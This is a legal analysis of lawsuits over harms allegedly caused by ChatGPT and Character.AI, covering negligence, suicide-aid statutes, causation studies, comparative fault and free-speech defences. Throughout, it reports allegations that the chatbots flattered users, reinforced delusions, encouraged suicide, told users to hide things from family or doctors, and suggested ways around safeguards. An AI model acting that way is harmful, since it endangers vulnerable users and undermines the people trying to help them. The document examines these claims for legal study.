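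*Tarasoff* is an imperfect precedent for the bank because it depends on a threat by the patient. The known allegations are that Soelberg saw his mother as a threat to him, and they do not include a flag on his account or a report from anyone who knew him. *Weirum* fits better because the bank can argue that ChatGPT made Soelberg more dangerous, as the radio contest did with the teenage drivers. On that theory, OpenAI should have designed a model that challenged his beliefs about his mother, whether or not anyone at the company knew of them.

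The woman who sued over her former boyfriend's stalking says OpenAI received direct warnings. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), describes him as a 53-year-old entrepreneur who believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. He allegedly had ChatGPT write dozens of clinical-sounding reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal. The next day it restored the account and apologized. He then emailed the company a link to one of the reports, which named Doe, and claimed he was writing 215 scientific papers. On November 13, Doe reported him as her stalker and asked OpenAI to ban him. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling," but she says she heard nothing more. His threats escalated, and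 police arrested him in January 2026.

Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, which usually concerns physical objects. Someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend can be liable to anyone the friend hits. Doe argues that OpenAI similarly gave ChatGPT back to a man it knew to be dangerous. She says it should have kept him off the service, investigated her report and warned the people he had named as targets.

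The November report is Doe's best evidence because it identified both the user and the victim. The August deactivation is less useful. A warning about weapons would not necessarily have shown OpenAI that the user was stalking someone, and the company may have had a good reason to restore his account. Doe's lawyers say the account already contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when OpenAI restored it, but they know of the title from a screenshot he sent around September 25, almost four weeks later. Doe does not have his chat logs, which could show when that conversation began.

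### Claims based on the ban on aiding suicide

Section 401(a) of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage someone to commit suicide. Four of the first eight suits, including Shamblin's, use it as a basis for claiming negligence per se, according to the lawyers' filing in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Raines' suit does not. Lines's lawyers cite the statute in their claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), under which he cannot recover damages for his injuries.

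Many of the alleged messages fit the words "advises" and "encourages" in section 401, but "deliberately" is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their son died by suicide while listening to Osbourne's music. A California appeals court said that violating section 401 requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to a suicide. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI can show participation more easily, because ChatGPT was answering one person during a crisis, whereas Osbourne had recorded a song for the public.

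The plaintiffs still have to prove intent. The law does not recognize a chatbot as having intentions, and nobody has identified an OpenAI employee who wanted any of these users to die. Lines's lawyers say a human who sent the same messages would face prosecution. That may be true, but a jury could examine what that person had been thinking. AB 316 bars companies from blaming an autonomous AI system, but it does not establish intent.

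The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI deliberately told the model to stay in conversations about suicide. But wanting to keep people talking is different from wanting them to die, and OpenAI could say it hoped they would feel heard and accept help. It could also argue that Lines cannot use section 401 because he survived.

Shamblin's parents also cite the law on involuntary manslaughter. It requires criminal negligence, which is far more serious than ordinary carelessness, but not an intent to kill. The higher standard makes it an odd choice for negligence per se, a rule meant to make carelessness easier to prove. If his parents could prove criminal negligence, they would hardly need the rule, though the same evidence could support punitive damages. The lawyers for Habib, Hill and Works have since announced claims of manslaughter and aiding suicide as well.

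### The claim against Sam Altman

Lines's final claim, negligent undertaking, names only Altman. Someone who volunteers to do a safety job for another person or company can be liable to outsiders if they do it carelessly. For example, a consultant who agrees to inspect a factory's brakes and skips half of them may have to compensate an injured worker. The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed to the victim, or that the injury resulted from reliance on the work.

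Lines's lawyers make the first two of these arguments. They say OpenAI owed its users a duty to make ChatGPT safe and had assigned that work to several internal teams. Altman allegedly took over the work when he moved up GPT-4o's release, then cut it short. This claim is a way to hold him personally responsible, since executives are not liable for a company's negligence just because they run it.

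The claim is weakest on whether Altman volunteered for anything. Setting a release date is an ordinary part of a chief executive's job, and choosing a bad one is not obviously the same as taking over the safety work. The lawyers say elsewhere in the complaint that he directed OpenAI's safety policies as chief executive, which makes it harder to argue that he took on someone else's job. They also refer to "Sam's death," probably because they copied the passage from Samuel Nelson's case.

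### Rescue, privacy and false alarms

OpenAI argues that it had no duty to rescue anyone. That argument is strong against a claim that the company should have sent an ambulance to Lines's home, which would have required it to intervene in a stranger's emergency, but weak against a claim that ChatGPT should not have encouraged him. A judge could therefore require OpenAI to avoid making a crisis worse without requiring it to call for help. Doe's demand for warnings goes further, and she will probably need to show that OpenAI had increased the danger or had a special relationship with the user.

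Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. To notice the pattern in Lines's messages, OpenAI would have had to analyze weeks of conversations about his religion and health, and perhaps let employees read some of them. Some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they don't want anyone else to know, and they might stop if they expected a visit from the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said its reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but it was not referring cases of self-harm, for privacy reasons.

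The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI already scans and stores conversations, so using the results to protect people would be a small step. Lines's lawyers weaken this reply by also objecting that ChatGPT built a psychiatric profile of him. They can reconcile these positions by saying that OpenAI used the information to keep him engaged when it should have used it to get him help. But a safety system that stores a diagnosis would still keep a kind of psychiatric record.

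Intervention can also go wrong. If 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users are in danger, a detector that finds all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 8 million false alarms a week, and only about one flag in eight would be correct. Sending police to the home of every flagged user would be impractical and dangerous. An alert to a parent could make things worse for a teenager whose parents are abusive. Ending the conversation may leave someone alone in a crisis, which is a reason for OpenAI's instruction not to end it.

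These problems are a good argument against automatic police visits but not against milder responses. Showing a hotline number does almost no harm when the alarm is false, and refusing to discuss methods does little. OpenAI could reserve human review for repeated or high-confidence flags, like those Adam's parents describe. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. This would give the user a source of help, which a flat refusal would not.

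### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has made several changes since the Raines sued. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had released earlier that month, made significant progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance. In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some sensitive conversations to models that spend longer reasoning before they answer. It also introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. In January 2026, it began using software to estimate which users are under 18.

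The Raines' lawyers call the parental controls superficial. They point out that parents have to find the controls and turn them on, and that a Washington Post reporter got around them in minutes. Their complaint also says the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. OpenAI had announced such alerts three weeks earlier, but only for cases in which its reviewers see signs of acute distress and the parent's and child's accounts are linked. The lawyers object mainly that OpenAI has not restored the 2022 rule on refusing self-harm content.

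An update in October 2025 seems to have had a larger effect. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI reported that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Lines's lawyers infer from the 27% figure that GPT-4o probably failed about 73% of the time in critical conversations. But OpenAI measured a different model on cases it chose for their difficulty, so the figure is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use.

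Lines's own account offers more direct evidence. On October 30, 2025, he asked GPT-4o to speak with "the I AM," a biblical name for God. The chatbot offered to stay with him but said it could not "role-play or impersonate a divine being." His lawyers say this proves that OpenAI could have prevented his delusions all along. The refusal suggests that OpenAI could make GPT-4o decline such role-play by October, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI knew how to do so in March.

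The lawyers may not be able to use the October update to prove negligence, because California's Evidence Code generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements that way. The rule is meant to keep companies from being afraid to make such improvements. The state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability, so Lines could use the update to support his design defect claim, but only if the judge accepts that ChatGPT is a product.

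## Whether ChatGPT caused the harm, and the user's own part in it

A plaintiff who proves that OpenAI was careless, or that ChatGPT was defective, must still prove that the carelessness or defect caused the injury. Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether conversations with a chatbot can cause or worsen psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking in anyone, from specific causation, which is whether they did so in this user.

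In an advice case, there is rarely any doubt about general causation, meaning whether the advice could cause this kind of harm. Doctors already know that a patient who stops taking a mood stabilizer may relapse, so Rosenthal mainly has to show that he would have kept taking his if ChatGPT had answered properly. In a delusion case such as Irwin's, OpenAI can dispute both whether a flattering chatbot can make a healthy man psychotic and whether ChatGPT did so to Irwin. Even complete chat logs would not settle the first question.

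### California's test

Jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which means a reasonable person would think it contributed more than trivially. It doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. But conduct is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Jurors would compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had designed and run ChatGPT properly, not if ChatGPT had never existed. For Allan Brooks, they would ask whether an honest answer about his theory of numbers in the first week would have ended his belief in it. He stopped believing in it after Google's Gemini gave him such an answer, which helps his case. For his failure-to-warn claim, jurors would instead have to guess whether he would have noticed a warning and acted on it.

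On medical questions, a plaintiff normally needs an expert who can say more than that a cause is possible. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), a woman blamed birth control pills for precancerous changes in her cervix. A California appeals court held that she had to show the pills were more likely than not the cause. Judges can also exclude speculative expert opinions, so the state of the research could determine the outcome of some of these suits before a jury hears them.

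### Patients and self-reported cases

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. The term is deliberately neutral about cause. Most reported cases involve delusions, more often grandiose than paranoid, and few involve hallucinations or disordered thinking.

Some of the best evidence comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the remaining notes by hand. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of the original group, they found that chatbot use had made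 psychosis worse. ChatGPT appeared by name in the notes of 15 of those patients.

The researchers judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and set off new symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. In six others, AI became the subject of the delusion. This pattern fits Michael Lines, who already had bipolar disorder, better than Irwin or Brooks, who report no earlier mental illness.

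However, 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Clinicians may also ask more questions, including about chatbots, when a patient becomes psychotic for the first time. The total is probably too low, because chatbot use appears in the notes only if someone mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down.

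Most of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That is weak evidence against the model, since ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users after then.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew. A support group, the Human Line Project, collected the reports through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the false beliefs. About 68% of all the reports involved ChatGPT.

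Because everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, the study can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The raters also agreed only moderately about which accounts described delusions. Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update at the start of that period, but those were also the months just before and after the survey opened, when events were fresh in people's minds.

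In the survey, about 55% of the people who wrote about themselves had a psychiatric diagnosis before the episode, compared with 9% of those described by relatives, friends or others. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, which probably explains much of the gap. This is relevant to how lawyers describe their clients, because a family's statement that someone had no history of mental illness needs checking against medical records.

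The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. Excerpts from his chats suggest that the chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The doctors attributed the mania to drugs and considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors. That conclusion would not rule out liability in California, where a contributing cause can be enough.

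*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that existing reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they do. A plaintiff's expert would therefore have to combine those reports with other evidence, such as experiments and the user's records.

### Randomized trials

A randomized trial can separate a chatbot's effects from existing differences between people who choose to use one and people who don't. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) says few trials have tried to measure chatbots' effect on mental health. Researchers cannot ethically try to make volunteers psychotic, so they measure milder outcomes such as loneliness.

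*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with researchers assigning them to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group and almost none in the non-personal group. The researchers concluded that this support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without it.

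*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports another trial, which assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a review of three small trials with a total of 190 older adults, also reports no statistically significant change in loneliness, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

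*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial at several institutions in which students used a wellbeing app called Flourish on about three and a half days a week. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, but it fell faster among those with it, who also became more resilient. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that AI can help people. The plaintiffs could answer that Flourish, unlike GPT-4o, was built for wellbeing, so the result supports their argument that a safer design was possible.

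In the experiment closest to the plaintiffs' theory, researchers assigned people to chatbots that were more or less sycophantic, the alleged defect, for three weeks. According to the summary in *Optimising for Flourishing*, people with the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with in-person interaction and were more likely to return to the chatbot. This supports the claim that flattery fosters dependence, but these effects are much less serious than spending 63 days in psychiatric facilities.

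Trials of this size could easily miss a serious but rare effect. Roughly 25 to 30 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, a group of 183 volunteers followed for three weeks would average about 0.003 new cases. Even if chatbots multiplied the risk by ten, the researchers would almost certainly see none. A finding of no average effect on loneliness therefore does little to rebut Irwin's claim.

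The Oxford Internet Institute's randomized study is more useful for the advice cases. About 1,300 people in Britain worked through written medical scenarios. Some used one of three chatbots, including GPT-4o, and the rest used whatever source they would normally consult. The chatbot users identified a relevant condition in only about a third of the scenarios. They did no better than the other group at identifying conditions or choosing what to do.

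OpenAI can use that result to argue that someone who consulted a search engine might have made the same mistake, in which case the chatbot made no difference. Scott Winters, the Florida pastor, can reply that the participants were imagining their symptoms and had one short conversation, while he says he received several hundred messages that reassured him about real symptoms.

### What OpenAI's user estimates can show

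OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%, which is 560,000 people out of 800 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million by February 2026, which would mean at least 630,000 people with such signs if the rate had not changed.

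Many of these people would have been ill anyway. If just 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users had a bipolar or psychotic disorder, that would be 8 million people, and some would have symptoms in any given week whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT. The 560,000 could consist entirely of such people, or it could include many whom ChatGPT had made worse.

Some of the flagged users may not be ill. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept false positives to find enough of the real cases. Suppose 240,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.04% of everyone else. That would add about 320,000 people, giving the same total of 560,000, and fewer than half of the flags would be correct.

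Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates. Their figure is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of all users in one week, so similar percentages would not be evidence that either is right.

Estimating whether ChatGPT caused harm requires comparing its users with similar people who do not use it, or following the same users as the model changed. OpenAI may have the data for the second approach, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could request it in discovery. If signs of mania rose among existing users when the sycophantic update arrived on April 25, 2025, and fell after the company withdrew it, that would be much better evidence than any single week's total.

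### Proving it for one user

To establish specific causation, an expert would compare the chat logs with the user's medical history and look for other explanations, such as drugs, lack of sleep or an illness that was already developing. If Lines's religious delusions appeared in his messages before any of GPT-4o's replies supported them, the chatbot did not start them, though it may have made them worse. Recovery after a user stops using the chatbot would help the plaintiff, but if the user also began taking medication in hospital, the medication could explain the recovery instead.

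A defendant is also liable for injuring an unusually vulnerable person, even if a healthy person would not have been hurt. A careless driver who bumps a man with brittle bones, for example, must pay for his fractures. Similarly, OpenAI could not escape liability to Lines, whom Tech Justice Law describes as manic at the time, by showing that its replies would not have harmed someone without bipolar disorder.

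The rule does not make a defendant pay for an illness the plaintiff already had. If Lines would have spent two weeks in hospital anyway and ChatGPT's replies extended his stay to six, he could recover damages for the extra four weeks. Experts may find it very hard to estimate how long a manic episode would otherwise have lasted. For someone like Irwin, who had no earlier diagnosis, OpenAI could argue that a first episode would have happened anyway.

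Suicide makes causation harder to prove because the person who died made the final decision. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could control it. The defendant can be liable if the carelessness produced an impulse the person could not control. OpenAI can use this rule against Zane Shamblin's parents, who must explain his state of mind without a known diagnosis. They can reply that a suicide should not break the chain of causation when the defendant is accused of encouraging it.

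### Dividing the fault

California lets jurors divide responsibility by percentage, a system called comparative fault. A plaintiff who was partly to blame can still recover damages, but receives less. The state's supreme court adopted the rule for negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to defective products three years later.

Suppose jurors value a user's losses at $1 million, with $600,000 for hospital bills and lost wages and $400,000 for suffering. They assign 60% of the fault to OpenAI, 30% to the user and 10% to a doctor who missed clear signs of mania. The user's 30% share reduces the total to $700,000.

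Under California law, OpenAI could then have to pay all of the remaining $420,000 in bills and wages, and could seek a contribution from the doctor. For suffering, it would owe only its own 60%, or $240,000. OpenAI would pay $660,000 in total, and the user would have to claim the last $40,000 from the doctor. If the user had died, the same 30% would reduce what the relatives could recover.

Jurors would judge users by different standards. They would compare a minor with a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience. An adult who was deeply delusional can argue that he was incapable of ordinary care and that ChatGPT helped make him so. Jurors may be more likely to find Rosenthal at fault if he was well when he decided to stop his medication and did not call his doctor first.

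### OpenAI's answer in Raine

On November 25, 2025, OpenAI filed its formal answer to the suit by Adam Raine's parents. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI wrote that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT." It said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. It also cited the more than 100 referrals to crisis resources and his statements that he had reached out to people who ignored him.

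OpenAI also attributed the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's misuse and unauthorized or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT, according to a passage quoted by TechSpot. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI said he had broken several rules. Users under 18 needed a parent's permission, and nobody was allowed to use ChatGPT for self-harm or to bypass its safety measures. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, a news aggregator's summary, also lists comparative fault among the defenses.

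Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing." He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act," Claims Journal reported. His colleague J. Eli Wade-Scott told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous for the company to shift liability, and that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to.

The misuse defense looks weak as a complete answer to the product claims. In California, misuse defeats such a claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's rules against using ChatGPT for self-harm and against teenagers signing up without a parent's permission suggest that it foresaw both. Bypassing safeguards is a more serious accusation, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT suggested how Adam could get around them. Even foreseeable misuse can still count toward Adam's share of the fault.

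Adam's earlier symptoms are more important. Under the rule about vulnerable victims, they do not excuse OpenAI if ChatGPT made him worse, but they support an argument that he might have died even without it. His parents can respond with the messages in which ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from confiding in his mother. If talking to her would have led to help, ChatGPT's reply made a difference.

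The count of more than 100 referrals is hard to interpret without the surrounding messages, because a referral that ends a dangerous conversation is very different from one that comes just before ChatGPT continues it. Adam's statement that people had ignored him may help OpenAI argue that others share the blame, though a depressed teenager may not notice when people try to help.

An answer deserves the same caution as a complaint, since lawyers wrote it to win the case. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted selectively and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. In a December update, it said the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision about the rest.

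### Terms of use and the Walters ruling

OpenAI could argue that users gave up the right to sue by accepting its terms, or that the terms and the notices inside ChatGPT warned users not to trust it.

The contract argument faces obstacles in California. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's supreme court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign, because people who need an essential service have little power to refuse such terms. A year later, in *Vandermark v. Ford*, the court held that a car dealer could not use its sales contract to avoid strict liability for an injury. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, which would help Adam's parents. In the Suzanne Adams case, the user was the son who killed her, and his acceptance of the terms would not ordinarily bind her estate.

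Warnings have already helped OpenAI win one case. In 2023, journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. It falsely told him that the suit accused radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he argued that disclaimers should not be enough to escape liability, and compared the company to a "neighborhood gossip" who adds that a story may not be true.

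The judge granted OpenAI summary judgment on May 19, 2025, for three separate reasons, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact, because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong, the chatbot had told him it could not open the link he gave it, and he discovered the error within about 90 minutes. Second, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no damage.

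Wilson Sonsini (2025), the firm that represented OpenAI, called the ruling "precedent-setting." But the law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the suit was so weak that it offers only limited insight into when AI companies might be liable. The ruling also came from a Georgia trial judge, so it does not bind a California court.

The legal question was also different, because defamation depends partly on whether a reader would take a statement as fact. It therefore mattered that Riehl did not believe ChatGPT. The injury plaintiffs say that the users did believe it and acted on what it said. A user who has become delusional may also be unable to take seriously a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In the suicide cases, the plaintiffs complain largely about encouragement, which is harmful even without a factual error.

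Part of the judge's reasoning may help the plaintiffs. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make false statements. The judge rejected this argument because it amounted to strict liability. California allows strict liability for defective products, so Brooks and Madden can make a similar argument under strict liability if Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product.

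The ruling is most useful to OpenAI in the advice cases, where a user could have checked a factual answer with a doctor. Jurors might assign some fault to Winters for relying on ChatGPT after people at his church urged him to go to the hospital. OpenAI would have a harder time making that argument against Bowen Wan if, as her parents say, ChatGPT advised her to keep the plan from her doctor, because the company could hardly rely on a warning that its own product had told her to ignore.

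## Whether free speech or Section 230 protects OpenAI

Disclaimers and a user's own fault may reduce what OpenAI has to pay, but two federal defenses could end some claims. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict or punish speech. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online services from liability for content that other people supply.

OpenAI raised Section 230 as one of its defenses in its November 2025 answer to the suit by Adam Raine's parents. In October 2026, the widow of a victim of the 2025 Florida State University shooting argued against a First Amendment defense in the federal litigation over the shooting, so OpenAI has apparently relied on that defense there. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that OpenAI won Mark Walters's defamation suit in Georgia on ordinary defamation grounds, not Section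 230.

The two defenses are difficult to combine. To claim free speech rights of its own, OpenAI has to treat ChatGPT's replies as its own speech, but Section 230 protects it only if someone else provided the words. A defendant may still plead inconsistent defenses, and OpenAI could avoid some of the conflict by relying on its users' right to read the replies.

### Damages as a restriction on speech

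The First Amendment restrains the government, but it can also apply when a family sues a company, because a court that orders damages is using the state's power. The Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a private libel suit for that reason in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A large verdict over a book could discourage publishers from printing similar books almost as effectively as a ban.

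Media companies have often defeated injury claims this way. When Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, over her son's suicide, the company's lawyers compared her suit to such cases over music, films and video games, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). They also argued that the order she wanted would interfere with users' right to receive speech, as AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* explains.

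The most relevant California precedent is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a suit over Ozzy Osbourne's music. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the song because Osbourne had not intended it to bring about a listener's imminent suicide. OpenAI could argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies for the same reason.

However, the court explained why Osbourne's case differed from *Weirum*, in which a radio station's live contest led to a fatal crash. Osbourne had recorded his song years earlier and had no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners. ChatGPT answers each user individually and responds to what that user has just written. Zane Shamblin's parents can therefore argue that their son's last conversation was more like the live contest than the recorded song. In *Weirum*, the California Supreme Court quickly rejected the station's free speech argument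 because the First Amendment does not excuse a defendant for causing physical injury merely because the defendant used words to do it.

The Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) might help OpenAI more. The defendant, a former nurse, had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court held that the state could not make it a crime to encourage or advise suicide, but could punish someone for assisting in one, even with words alone. OpenAI could use the first part of that ruling against claims based on California's similar statute. The ruling would be less useful where ChatGPT allegedly gave practical help.

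### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that chatbot output is speech. FIRE, a free speech organization, argues that developers make expressive choices when they train and adjust a model, and that users add their own expression through their prompts. It does not claim that the chatbot itself has rights. It argues that arranging words into an intelligible message is speech whatever tool someone uses, and that the Constitution protects creating and receiving speech as well as distributing it.

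The main objection is that nobody at OpenAI meant to say what ChatGPT told Shamblin or Allan Brooks. No OpenAI employee had an opinion of Brooks's theory, as an author who called it brilliant would. The chief executive of Anthropic, a rival developer, has written that developers do not know precisely why a model "chooses certain words over others," according to National Law Review. That makes it hard to call a particular reply the company's message. Training a model to be agreeable is a human choice, but it may be closer to choosing how a product works than to expressing an idea.

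The objection is weaker against users' right to read what chatbots write. If a state made it illegal for chatbots to criticize the governor, most people would call this censorship even though no employee had written the criticism, because the state would be controlling what people could read. FIRE's most persuasive point is that such a law would be allowed if AI output never counted as speech.

A court could treat ChatGPT's output as speech and still hold OpenAI liable, as it can with a newspaper that prints a damaging lie. In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation suit against Google over false accusations by its Bard chatbot. She acknowledged that the case might raise new issues but relied on ordinary defamation precedents at that stage, according to Claims Journal (2026). The law professor Eric Goldman told Daily Journal that the First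 Amendment was untested for AI output. He suggested that if the amendment applies, it might protect the Raine conversations in the same way as a book about suicide.

The plaintiffs also say they object to ChatGPT's design, not its opinions. Judges more readily accept rules that apply regardless of what someone says, such as a time limit on every conversation. Michael Lines's complaint that GPT-4o spoke to him as God is harder to present as an objection to design, because the role consisted of words. OpenAI could even call a chatbot's humanlike manner expression, since it is partly a matter of tone.

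### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando considered these arguments in May 2025. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died after prolonged conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. She attached Conway's order on the defendants' motions to dismiss.

Conway first held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights. A defendant normally cannot rely on someone else's rights, but the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law that limited which young adults could buy from her. Conway considered Character Technologies' position similar because Garcia wanted to restrict what the company could provide to users.

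The company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech. It compared the chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which involve protected speech. Conway wrote that the company had not explained the similarity. Video games, for instance, communicate ideas through plot and dialogue, and the company needed to explain how a language model's words do something similar.

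She also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select posts. Barrett had distinguished between two ways of using software to remove posts. A company might use an algorithm to carry out its own decision to exclude a message, or it might leave an AI tool to determine what counts as hateful. In the second case, she suggested, perhaps no human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case and wrote that, at that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

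That is narrower than the account in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), where the plaintiff's lawyers wrote that the outputs "are not protected speech." Conway had left the question open, and the company could have raised it again with better arguments or more evidence. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling a misjudgment, and FIRE argued that it overlooked the expressive choices of developers and users.

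Conway treated Character.AI as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, and the programming that gave characters human mannerisms. She reasoned that even if the conversations themselves harmed Sewell, the alleged defects had made them possible. This reasoning favors plaintiffs, because almost any harmful reply depends on some feature of the software.

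Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk and can control it, and Conway held that releasing Character.AI could meet that test. Garcia could not base the duty on a special relationship like the one a hospital has with a patient in its custody.

Most of Garcia's other claims also survived, including failure to warn, unjust enrichment, deceptive practices and negligence per se. The deceptive practices claim was based partly on characters that insisted they were real people. The negligence per se claim was based on a Florida law against exposing minors to simulated sexual activity online. Both sides had offered only brief assertions about whether the chats violated that law, so Conway's decision to let the claim continue is weak support for the licensing claim against OpenAI.

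Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and had not been directed at Garcia. She also dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, but kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies. She let Character Technologies' two founders renew their argument that a Florida court had no authority over them.

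Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes the brief FIRE filed in support. Conway refused in July 2025. In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, before a jury had decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death or an appeals court had decided whether its output was speech. Conway's order on the motion to dismiss also left Section 230 unresolved, because the company had not relied on it in that motion.

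### Professional advice after Chiles v. Salazar

Rosenthal's case raises the narrower issue of how far a state may regulate advice that would normally come from a doctor. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. It went further on March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*.

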